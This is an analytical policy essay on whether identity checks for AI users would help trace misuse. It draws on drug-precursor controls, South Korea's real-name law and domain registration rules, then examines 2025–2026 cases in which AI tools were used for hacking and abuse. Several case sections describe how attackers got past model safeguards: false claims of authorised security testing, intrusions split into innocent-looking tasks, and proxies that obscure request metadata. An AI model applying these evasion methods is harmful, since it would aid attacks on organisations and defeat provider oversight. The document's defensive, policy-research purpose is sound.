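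An AI provider faces the same choice when it notices a suspicious account. Closing the account at once prevents further harm through it, but also warns the user and ends the log. Leaving it open for a few days might reveal an address, a payment or an accomplice, but the provider risks helping with another crime. KYC doesn't remove this conflict, although closing the account early does less harm to the investigation if the provider has a reliable name.

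The purchase records helped some investigators. A Tennessee task force set an alert on a man it already knew about, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and established that he had sold it to a drug maker in Mississippi. In Iowa, officers who had already identified a suspect used the records to estimate how much medicine he had diverted and to decide which shops' video to collect. Other officers told GAO that they didn't use the records to find suspects and relied instead on informants, hotlines and traffic stops. In these examples, the records did more to build cases against known suspects than to identify new ones.

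### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription as well as identification. In Mississippi, sales fell from about 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Lab incidents there fell by 66 percent from their peak, to about 321.

Other changes in the same years make the effect hard to isolate. Lab incidents also fell by more than half in Arkansas and Louisiana, which had no such rule for most of the period. The DEA ran out of money to clean up labs for much of 2011, which gave police less reason to report them. In Oregon, incidents had already fallen by nearly 63 percent before the prescription rule began, and in neighbouring states they fell by 76 to 94 percent between 2005 and 2011.

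Statistical studies have produced different results for Oregon. GAO estimates that the prescription rule cut the rate of incidents there by over 90 percent. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of research on controlling the chemicals used to make drugs, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report that an earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues found no effect. Cunningham's team thought Oregon had too few labs left for the rule to make a difference. For Mississippi, two studies estimated that lab seizures fell by 50 and 77 percent.

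Missouri offers a cleaner comparison because only some towns and counties required prescriptions for pseudoephedrine. Between 2010 and 2011, meth lab incidents rose by nearly 7 percent across the state but fell by almost half in the southeast, where most of those communities were. The southeast had the same state law and the same shortage of federal cleanup money as the rest of Missouri.

The prescription rules also pushed buyers across state lines. Purchase records from neighbouring states show that people with Mississippi identity cards made over 172,000 purchases in other states after those states joined the tracking system, and people with Oregon cards made over 30,000 in less than a year. Many of these buyers may have only wanted to treat a cold. But whenever Oregon police could establish where a lab's pseudoephedrine came from, it had come from a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama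 later stopped selling to most Mississippi residents without a prescription, which made it harder for them to avoid the rules this way.

Towns benefited from having fewer methamphetamine labs. Oregon's lab cleanup costs fell from almost $980,000 in 2002 to about $43,000 in 2011, though some of that fall came before the prescription rule. A state official reported that Oregon had not removed a child from a home with a working lab since 2007. But methamphetamine remained widely available there, and the study that found a 77 percent fall in Mississippi's labs found no change in the drug's price.

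### Imported methamphetamine

Mexican producers replaced much of what the small labs had made. Freylejer and Orr (2023), as summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimate that the controls at least doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States. The imported share of the market rose from around 60 percent to 75–85 percent near the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to 60–75 percent in the areas farthest from it.

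Freylejer and Orr disagree with Dobkin's team about prices. They estimate that the laws raised the drug's price by 30 to 35 percent near the border and by 40 to 55 percent far from it, and that the increase would have been several times as large without imports. Another study in the review found that larceny, burglary and aggravated assault rose by about 3 to 4 percent after the state laws. Users who had to buy what they once made may have stolen to pay for it, though the figures can't establish the reason.

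Small methamphetamine labs have now almost disappeared. The Michigan broadcaster FOX 17 reported that police seized about 23,700 labs across the country in 2004 and about 890 in 2019, and linked the fall to the decision to move pseudoephedrine behind the counter. That explanation is incomplete, because the number of labs rose for years after 2007 under the same rule. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* explains that American producers couldn't match the quantity or quality of Mexican methamphetamine. Over 98 percent of the samples in its 2023 analysis were made by a method that doesn't need pseudoephedrine, and average purity is close to 95 percent.

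A police force could therefore have reported great success against the regulated route while the drug became purer and killed more people. US deaths from the group of stimulants that includes methamphetamine rose every year from 2011 to 2023, when they reached 36,251. Provisional figures then showed a fall. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to treat a fall in the number of abusive accounts closed by covered providers as a fall in misuse. A better measure would include frauds and attacks committed with any model, though these are much harder to count.

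### A database that Australian police could read

Queensland tested the logbook idea with better records through Project STOP, an online database that began in November 2005. Before selling pseudoephedrine, a pharmacist enters the number of the customer's photo identification. If the customer has bought some recently, the pharmacist sees their purchases from the previous 100 days. The pharmacist can allow the sale, refuse it, or make a "safety sale", which goes through but records a suspicion. A safety sale protects a pharmacist who is afraid of the customer and gives the police a lead.

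Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion*, examined eight years of these records. Pharmacists refused an average of 2.4 percent of transactions and marked 2.1 percent as safety sales. The system seems to have constrained the most conspicuous buyers. Among people who made more than 20 purchases a year, the busiest buyer of 2007 visited 132 pharmacies and the busiest of 2013 visited 19. The number of people buying that often peaked at 648 in 2010 and was 461 in 2013.

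About three-quarters of customers in any given year made a single purchase, so a recruit who bought once for an organiser would have been very hard to spot. The records could expose a person who bought repeatedly under their own name, but not an organiser who used a new recruit each time.

The effect on labs is ambiguous. Police discoveries of methamphetamine labs were already falling by about 1 percent a month before the system began, and they continued to fall at the same rate afterwards. Then, from July 2008, just after the system had reached 90 percent of pharmacies, discoveries rose by 8.6 percent a month for about a year, enough to nearly triple the rate. Perhaps there were more labs, or the police had become better at finding them because they could now see nearly all the sales.

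Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, analysed 16 years of Queensland police records. After the database began, recorded production offences fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. Recorded possession offences didn't change significantly, while recorded supply offences rose significantly. Supply offences may have risen because police used the database to catch dealers, or because dealers were selling more imported drugs. Australian authorities later found more pseudoephedrine at the border and thought the pharmacy controls might be the reason.

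This ambiguity would also affect an AI rule. If the rule helped investigators, recorded AI offences might rise, and critics would see that as failure. Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which figures would count as success. The share of provider responses that identify a previously unknown suspect would be more informative than the number of recorded offences.

### Real names on South Korean websites

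South Korea's identity rule applied to people who wrote online, so it resembles an AI rule more closely than a pharmacy log does. It followed several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a message, using the person's state-issued resident number. The rule covered 37 sites at first and 153 from 2009, when the threshold fell to 100,000. Users could still post under nicknames, but the site could connect each nickname to a person. People convicted of libel faced up to three years in prison or a fine of about $20,000.

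Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected over two million messages from a popular politics forum where people used nicknames, and compared them with messages from a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names. They searched both sets for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions before and after the law, using the same months of 2006 as a further check. The share of aggressive messages fell on the nickname forum but not on the real-name forum, and the law didn't seem to reduce the number of participants.

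The fall came from people who posted often, and those who posted once or twice a month hardly changed. This matters for AI because frequent users have accounts they would like to keep and many past messages that could count against them, while someone who joins to write one threatening letter has neither.

The study probably can't isolate the effect of the identity check. Most large Korean sites had already verified their members at sign-up, and existing members didn't have to do anything new when the law began. The law changed how likely these members thought punishment was, but not what the sites knew about them. Korea also held a presidential election in December 2007, within the six months after the law that Cho and Kim examined, and there was no such election in the same months of 2006. A list of forbidden words will also miss people who start spelling those words differently.

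The regulator's own figures show a smaller change. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008, a drop of about one-fifteenth. Neither study measured whether the police identified more libellers than before, which is the question that matters most for tracing.

The sites had meanwhile collected large amounts of personal data, and a breach exposed information on over 35 million Koreans, more than half the population. A stolen registration number harms its owner and can help a thief pass later identity checks under that person's name, so mandatory collection can weaken the checks it was meant to support. Anthropic has an outside company hold identity images, which moves this risk to another business without removing it.

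South Korea's real-name law was also hard to enforce against foreign companies. In 2009 Google disabled YouTube uploads there rather than verify users. On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court struck the law down. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reported that the eight judges agreed unanimously and thought the law discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. The court also found that the law had done little to reduce the libel it was meant to stop, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012).

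After that ruling, the Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to four, a similar identity requirement for message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The court distinguished those boards from ordinary websites. A narrow rule for particular AI products, such as the security tools that already require verification, might survive a legal challenge more easily than a rule for all chatbot users, though this would depend on each country's constitution.

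### Spam and the market for web addresses

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues point out in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* that almost every internet scam depends on a web address that victims can open. The registrar that sells the address can ask who is buying it. For years, addresses ending in .cn, China's national domain, were cheap and very easy to get. One investigator told Krebs on Security (2010) that a single person would typically register hundreds or thousands of .cn spam addresses every day.

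In December 2009 China's domain regulator began requiring applicants for .cn domains to submit a paper form with a photocopy of their identification, and companies to provide their credentials and a stamped seal. Just over two months later, Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010) reported that the number of spam messages with .cn addresses had dropped and that Russian .ru addresses had replaced them. According to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, the security company M86 found that by August a third of the distinct addresses in the spam it examined were Russian.

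The new rule was probably not the only reason spammers left. Spamhaus (2009), an organisation that tracks spam, noted that .cn addresses already had such a bad reputation that many foreign networks were blocking emails that contained them, which would have given spammers a reason to switch anyway. The figures also count addresses by country, so they can't show whether people received less spam overall or whether fewer victims lost money.

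Russia then introduced its own rule, which from April 1, 2010 required anyone applying for a .ru address to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers. This time, Network Computing reported, M86 found that registrars had not seen much change in the volume of spam registrations. One registrar, Naunet, had handled about 4,000 new spam addresses in a month, and another, Reg.ru, about 1,800.

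China and Russia asked for much the same documents but got different results, perhaps because they enforced their rules differently. China's regulator had publicly criticised particular registrars for inaccurate customer records a week before its rule took effect, so registrars had reason to expect someone to check the paperwork. If two registrars could sell thousands of spam addresses a month under the Russian rule, either nobody was checking the passports or the passports didn't belong to the spammers. The paper form may also have mattered more than the identity on it, because a person who registers a thousand addresses a day with a script can't easily post a thousand forms.

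None of these reports describes the police using a passport copy to find a spammer. The .cn rule seems to have worked by making addresses slower and more expensive to obtain, and making replacement AI accounts harder to obtain would work in much the same way. If that is the aim, a provider could partly achieve it with deposits, waiting periods or low limits for new accounts, without storing anybody's passport.

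### What the successful rules had in common

Drug controls provide the largest set of cases to compare. Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 measures against the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The table divides the measures by where they applied.

| Where the measure applied | Measures studied | Effective measures |
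|---|---|---|
| Wholesale sales | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

Wholesale rules worked more often than retail rules, but the sample is small. If both kinds were equally effective, a gap at least this large in favour of wholesale rules would still appear by chance about one time in five. The measures of effectiveness also differed. Some retail rules counted as effective because lab seizures fell, while several wholesale rules were followed by higher drug prices or fewer hospital admissions. In 7 of the 26 studies, there was a high risk that some other event had influenced the results.

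The best precedent for KYC records is a US law that took effect in 1989 and required the few wholesalers of listed chemicals to keep sales records for investigators to inspect. Heroin prices then rose by 93 percent and purity fell by 40 percent, with effects that lasted two to five years. Methamphetamine admissions to California hospitals fell by 35 percent. Wholesalers have relatively few customers, who each buy a lot, so they can notice an unfamiliar customer with a large order more easily than a pharmacy can pick out a suspicious buyer among thousands of strangers who each want one box.

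Like wholesalers, the companies that provide the strongest AI models are few, but they serve large numbers of customers, as pharmacies do. OpenAI alone has more than a billion weekly users. The rule would be most likely to work for large business customers, including the resellers and apps that buy in bulk, and these are also the customers a provider could most easily afford to check properly.

US controls on methamphetamine ingredients failed repeatedly because each one left another source open. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. A 1993 law covered some tablets, and laws of 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits but exempted medicine in blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues write that each federal effort led producers to switch to whatever remained unregulated. These switches included the shifts to cold medicine and to Mexican production.

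Cocaine is an example of what can happen when a government also regulates the substitute. The 1989 controls covered a chemical that cocaine producers used, and in the early 2000s US production and exports of a direct replacement surged. After the government regulated the replacement in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 percent, with little sign of recovery even after several years. The regulation may not explain the whole change, because the estimates compare the years before and after it, and other events could have contributed. For AI misuse, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model on a machine that no provider controls, which a rule for providers can't cover.

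A purchase limit works only if an offender needs more than the limit and can't easily buy under other names. Meth makers needed many boxes of pseudoephedrine, so the limits hindered them until they got other people to buy boxes for them, a practice called smurfing. Limits on AI accounts would likewise hinder someone who needs millions of answers, but would hardly affect someone who wants ten blackmail letters.

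A limit also has to apply across sellers. Electronic tracking improved on paper records because it counted a customer's purchases in every participating shop and state. AI companies would need a shared count too, but it wouldn't have to contain names or requests. Providers could compare scrambled document numbers to see whether the same passport had opened accounts elsewhere. The scrambled numbers would still need strict protection, because there are few enough possible document numbers for an attacker to try them all.

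In these cases, records were useful when someone who could act on them read them. In Tennessee, a task force had an alert on one man, and in Queensland, a pharmacist could see 100 days of purchases. Mississippi's doctors had to decide whether each patient needed the medicine, and sales fell by three-quarters. The Russian registrars collected passport copies but kept selling web addresses to spammers.

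An AI provider can use software to examine every request, whereas a pharmacist sees only that someone wants a box of tablets. But someone has to follow up on what the software flags, and under zero data retention or private inference the provider may have no text to review.

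## How people who misused AI were identified

AI companies and security firms investigate suspicious activity and publish some of their findings. The table compares twelve cases from 2025 and 2026. The last column is a judgement about whether a checked identity document would have helped investigators name the offender, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of these judgements.

| Case | Who noticed | What pointed to a person or group | Identity data the provider had | Who has been named or charged | Would a verified identity have helped? |
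|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on South Korean financial firms, autumn 2026 | Banks and officials | Files the attacker left open online | Not public; one provider probably knew only a reseller | Nobody by October 8 | Possibly |
| Espionage against over 200 organisations, October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Files left open online | Not public | A Chinese-linked group | Unlikely |
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | Files left open online | Not public | Nobody | Possibly |
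| Espionage using Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic | Not public | Not public | A Chinese state-backed group | Unlikely |
| Sellers of stolen Microsoft access, 2025 | Microsoft | Websites, code pages and evidence from a lawsuit | Names of the customers whose keys thieves stole | Four people, in a civil suit | No |
| Buyers of that stolen access, 2025 | Microsoft | Nicknames and apparent countries | Names of the customers whose keys thieves stole | Nobody | No |
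| Korean-language malware work | OpenAI | Language, working hours and tasks | Not public | Nobody | Unclear |
| Mass copying of Claude's answers, February 2026 | Anthropic | IP addresses, payments and request metadata | Fraudulent account details | Three companies | Unclear |
| LameHug malware, July 2025 | Ukraine's CERT-UA | Not public | Probably names of theft victims | A Russian state-backed group | No |
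| PROMPTFLUX malware, June 2025 | Google | File names typical of criminals | A Gemini account, details not public | Nobody | Possibly |
| ChatGPT user under a US warrant, 2025 | Undercover agents | What he told them about himself | Not public | One man, charged | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | OpenAI, eight months earlier | The shooting itself | Not public | The attacker, who died | Not to name the attacker |

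There is no public evidence in any of these cases that the name on an AI account led investigators to an offender. But the identity data column matters most for KYC, and in eight of the twelve cases the companies have published only some of that data or none.

The sample is also biased because a company can publish only the cases it caught, and an offender who behaves like an ordinary customer is less likely to be caught. CrowdStrike's three cases cover six attackers, all of whom had left their servers publicly accessible. If one attacker in ten makes that mistake, those six represent about sixty attackers.

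Another bias makes identity records look less useful than they are. When police get a name from a provider through a legal demand, it goes into a case file, not a threat report. Security firms can't compel AI companies to hand over account records, so their reports rely on other clues. Threat reports also tend to describe groups rather than individuals. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to 37 groups by code number. The table is therefore better evidence of how people can be found without identity checks than of how often those checks work.

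### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

The first breaches came to light on September 30, 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that within a week the breaches had affected seven institutions and at least 68,000 people. By October 22, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies and estimated that roughly 100,000 people were affected. The breach at Shinhan Bank alone exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers.

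The attacker broke into the banks' outer systems, not their central ones. At one bank this was a website where loan brokers checked the progress of applications, and at another it was a mobile system for staff. For *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) interviewed Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated. Asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." He also blamed the banks for leaving the outer systems poorly protected.

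The main tool was ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026 for testing a network's defences. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to another company's model, which looks for weak points and tries to exploit them.

*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) explains how CrowdStrike traced the attacks in its October 7 report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), to the attacker's files. CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to a single IP address. The machine at that address was running ARTEX and had a folder that anyone could open, which held an instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The file included a prompt in Chinese with instructions for carrying out the attacks. It also included another address, in Hong Kong, which turned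 out to be the attacker's main server. Open folders on that server contained ARTEX settings, memory files and the histories of Claude Code sessions.

Claude Code saves conversation histories on the user's own computer, which let CrowdStrike read the attacker's conversations without asking an AI company for anything. Those copies would have been there even if no provider had kept logs.

The attack involved models from at least three companies. ARTEX mostly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. For some of the Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from xAI. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and can send its requests to another company's model, so a Claude Code history doesn't prove that Claude wrote the answers. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that nobody has said which model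 the remaining sessions used.

The same article quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via" a service that was probably a reseller. If so, DeepSeek's customer was the reseller.

The clue to the user's identity came from a session in which they asked for help with a résumé for a security researcher job. The details included an age of 26, a university in Guangdong province, a home in the city of Maoming and a Telegram account, though the user had first given a date of birth in September 2007, which would make them 19. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that the résumé also listed the results of the attacks. That would link its author to the crime much more firmly than the folder where it was stored, since a shared server can hold several people's files.

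CrowdStrike thinks the details in its report probably belong to the attacker in the South Korean bank breaches, but says it cannot firmly link them to the attacker or rely on them to confirm an identity. It has moderate confidence only in the broader judgement that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Reuters called a phone number from the report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter (Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, 2026). South Korean police opened a formal investigation on October 6. Two days later, the authorities had still not identified anyone (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026).

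Avis cites the case as an argument against identity checks, writing that the hacker was caught without one and that a register of AI users would have done no better because he was hiding behind nothing at all. She is right that the lead did not come from KYC, but the attacker had not been caught when she wrote and did hide in some ways. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police had found 28 IP addresses connected with the attacks, most of which concealed where the traffic came from. If the attacker used DeepSeek through a reseller, that would have added another layer of concealment.

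An identity check at DeepSeek would probably have produced the reseller's name, and the police would then have needed the reseller's own records. Checks at Zhipu AI and xAI might have helped more. If the attacker opened accounts with them directly, a verified identity document could confirm the résumé or rule it out, which would also matter a great deal to a man in Guangdong who may have had nothing to do with the campaign. The campaign lasted about two weeks, so a provider that kept logs for 30 days would still have had them when CrowdStrike published. But South Korean police would have had to get the records from a Chinese company and an American one, and the attacker may have bought all the access from the same reseller.

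In this case, KYC would most likely have helped investigators check a lead they already had, much as pharmacy records did for officers in Iowa.

### Other attackers who left their files open

CrowdStrike found ARTEX again a few weeks later, this time used by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. A single ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from October 17. The whole campaign had more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that the controller occasionally exposed the attackers' tools, target files and transcripts to the internet. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek and another commercial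 model.

CrowdStrike named a group but no individuals. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the attribution by early November. If the attribution is right, passport checks would probably have added little, because a group with state support should be able to supply real documents in other people's names.

Of the other four groups, one worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. CrowdStrike studied these groups' attacks between May and August 2026, which mostly used versions of Claude and of DeepSeek's open-weight models. The group working in Spanish and English broke into at least 15 Argentine health care organisations. The Russian and Indonesian speakers showed less skill but still got into several targets.

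Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that all four groups got round the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. A provider could have tested that claim with an identity check that required proof of the security firm and its client, as Anthropic now does for its higher levels of access. But the check would have been a way to refuse the work rather than identify the users, and it would have had no effect on a group running DeepSeek's models on its own machines.

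### Noticing an account without knowing whose it is

The clearest example of detection by behaviour is Anthropic's discovery of an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code that split an intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The human operators chose targets and approved the important steps, working for minutes where Claude worked for hours.

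Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the activity that exposed the attackers. The attack was sustained, and at its peak it made thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than anyone could type. Claude was also reading far more than it wrote, because it was analysing stolen data. Anthropic could notice these signs from a log of requests, without knowing anyone's legal name. Over the ten days after it noticed the attack, Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

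By the time the group was detected, it had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. A provider that monitors behaviour has to wait until there is enough activity to look suspicious, whereas an identity check happens before the first request.

In its report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but did not name anyone or explain how it reached that attribution or what the account holders had told it about themselves. A passport check might have given Anthropic only the names of stand-ins. Checking employers would have been more useful, because the operators' cover story depended on jobs they did not have.

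OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a set of accounts that the company found in a similar way. Their users worked in Korean, and many were active in the same narrow periods of the day. Each account seemed to stick to one job, so one might convert Chrome browser extensions for Apple's Safari while another set up private networks on Windows servers. OpenAI also found draft phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency, that posed as messages from government bodies and financial companies.

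Most of these jobs would look innocent on their own, since plenty of developers convert browser extensions. A group of accounts that are active during the same hours but never work on each other's tasks looks odd. If OpenAI had verified every user, it might have found one name behind all the accounts, which would have been excellent evidence. If it had found a different name on each, the shared hours would still have been the main clue, but investigators would have had a list of people to question.

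Clues of this kind can stop working once offenders know about them. In February 2026, Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies partly through request metadata, such as the time and origin of each request. In September, a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), described how such companies avoid this. It names six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and says they send requests through aggregators that automatically obscure the user's metadata, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another.

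The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so one verified name could cover a whole office. They spread the work across several AI providers, so each provider sees only part of the pattern unless the providers compare logs.

### Microsoft and the trade in stolen access

Microsoft went further than most companies by taking to court a network it calls Storm-2139, which stole API keys from customers of its Azure cloud service. The keys gave the network access to OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members altered the service to bypass its safeguards, then resold access with instructions for making harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities.

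In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of "Does", the name American courts use for defendants who have not yet been identified. By February 2025 it could give more detail about them in its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), which describes two groups of people. Microsoft had much more success identifying one group than the other.

| Role in the scheme, as Microsoft alleges | People described | Named | Not named |
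|---|---|---|---|
| Built or ran the tools and sold access | 6 | 4 | One in Illinois, and one in Austria known by a nickname |
| Used the access | 7 | 0 | Four known by nicknames, three by country only |

If sellers and buyers had been equally easy to name, the chance that all four people named would be among the six sellers was only about one in fifty. The difference may be partly because Microsoft tried harder to identify sellers, since it had more reason to pursue the people who kept the scheme running. But sellers also leave more traces, because they need a website, a place to publish their code and a reputation under a steady nickname, while buyers need only a nickname, which they can change.

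Microsoft says it learned the names "through investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can make others hand over evidence. The complaint mentions websites, published code and an Amazon server, so the companies that hosted them are likely sources. Microsoft doesn't say which of them helped.

The lawsuit also led to a court order that let Microsoft seize one of the network's websites. After the filings became public in January 2025, some members blamed each other, and others published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that some suspected members then emailed Microsoft.

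Stricter checks on Microsoft's customers would only have confirmed the victims' names, as with the stolen keys in LameHug. A KYC duty on resellers would not have affected sellers whose whole business was theft.

Microsoft seems to know who the person in Illinois is, but dropped its claims against them to avoid complications if there was also a criminal case. The table can therefore mislead, because a company or the police may know who someone is even when the public report names nobody.

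### When a provider and the police have to deal with each other

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were investigating a man they suspected of running child abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts and the answers. The agents used the warrant to request information from OpenAI about whoever had written the prompts.

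The trace was unusually easy to attempt because the agents knew that the man had used AI and which provider he had used, and they had the exact words. A detective with a phishing email would normally know none of these things. Even so, the agents identified him from personal details he had let slip in conversation, and didn't need OpenAI's data to do so. He was using ChatGPT for something other than his alleged crimes, so the case shows that an AI account, like an email account, can provide evidence about any suspect.

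The Tumbler Ridge case raises a different problem, because the provider had noticed the user but had not told the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025 and closed it. Its staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided the messages didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

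In this case the log existed and a person had reviewed it. A verified name would have mattered only if OpenAI had decided to pass it on. It could then have mattered a lot, because the police can visit someone much sooner if they have a name and address than if they have only an email account.

OpenAI later said that the attacker had opened a second account, which it found only after the police released the attacker's name. Identity checks that limited each person to one verified account could also have exposed that attempt immediately, and a banned user's return might have worried staff more than a single flagged conversation did.

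A KYC rule doesn't determine when a provider should call the police, and a low threshold would produce a lot of calls. If one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users wrote something alarming enough to report, a billion users would generate 10,000 reports a week, nearly all of them about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

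## What the rules cost and where users would go instead

Identity checks cost money even if the police never ask for a record. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its draft rule of January 2024, which would have made US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, would cost the industry between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover or how many customers each would have to check.

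| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that would need a new identity programme | 20 | 1,837 |
| New foreign accounts per company each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff time to check one account | 20 minutes ($39) | 20 minutes ($39) |
| Updates to the programme each year | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of each update | $4,872 | $13,208 |

The high estimate probably includes too many companies. It adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers to 25 core cloud companies, although the department thought most of the resellers didn't sell cloud services. But even 1,000 new accounts a year is surely too few for the four large companies that the department says dominate the market. A company that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million at the department's rate. In practice it would automate the check instead of paying a manager $118 an hour, the department's figure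 for wages and overheads.

The estimate counts only staff time, leaving out software, secure storage and the customers who go elsewhere. The department also lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, so it could not say whether the rule would be worth its cost.

### Why a small host would pay more per customer

Much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of customers. A company has to read the rule, design a programme, update it and certify it every year. The department's figures for these tasks add up to about $8,100 to $44,700 a year for a company with no foreign resellers and no foreign customers training large models. The table divides that sum among the customers of two imaginary hosts.

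| Cost per new foreign account | Host with 100 a year | Host with 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $81 to $447 | 8 to 45 cents |
| Staff time | $39 | $39 |
| Total | $120 to $486 | About $39 |

If the small host charges $20 a month for a server, a customer who stays a year brings in $240. On the high estimate, the host would lose money on every new foreign customer and might reasonably stop accepting them. The fixed costs would barely affect the large host.

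The department let companies adopt another provider's programme, but this offers limited relief because designing the programme accounts for only $1,256 of the yearly cost. Most of the rest goes on updates and lawyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered exempting small companies but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could use even a small unregulated host. That is a fair point, since an exemption would show offenders which providers to use, but the resulting rule favours the largest companies.

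The cost of each check matters more for consumer AI. Checking a billion ChatGPT users at 20 minutes each would take 333 million hours of staff time and cost $39 billion. Even if software could do it for $1 a person, it would cost $1 billion, not counting users' time.

### Would customers leave?

Some commenters on the department's earlier notice predicted that foreign customers would move to cloud companies headquartered abroad. They were talking about the proposed power to cut off particular countries or people, not the identity checks. The risk of suddenly losing its servers gives a business a stronger reason to leave than having to upload a passport.

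The industry disliked the rest of the plan too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association, signed a joint letter asking the Commerce Department to reconsider and wrote of "grave concerns" about the likely harm. Its members would have paid for the checks, so its objections are weak evidence of how customers would behave.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many customers gave up when asked for identification. Either company could find out with a simple experiment. It could ask a random tenth of new customers for a passport, then compare the share of each group that finishes signing up and the share whose accounts it later closes for abuse. If the passport group had 20 percent fewer sign-ups but only 2 percent fewer closures, the check would mostly be driving away innocent people. If it had 60 percent fewer closures, the company might think the lost sales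 worthwhile, though it still wouldn't know where the abusers had gone.

Some customers may stay with their provider and hide their location. People in US states that require age checks for pornography sites can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. The draft cloud rule applied only to foreigners, so a foreign customer might have avoided it by using a VPN to appear American, if the host relied on IP addresses to identify foreigners.

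### What attackers already use

Many attackers already use services that a KYC rule would struggle to cover, probably because those services are cheap. Staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the current wave of AI-driven attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to free hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

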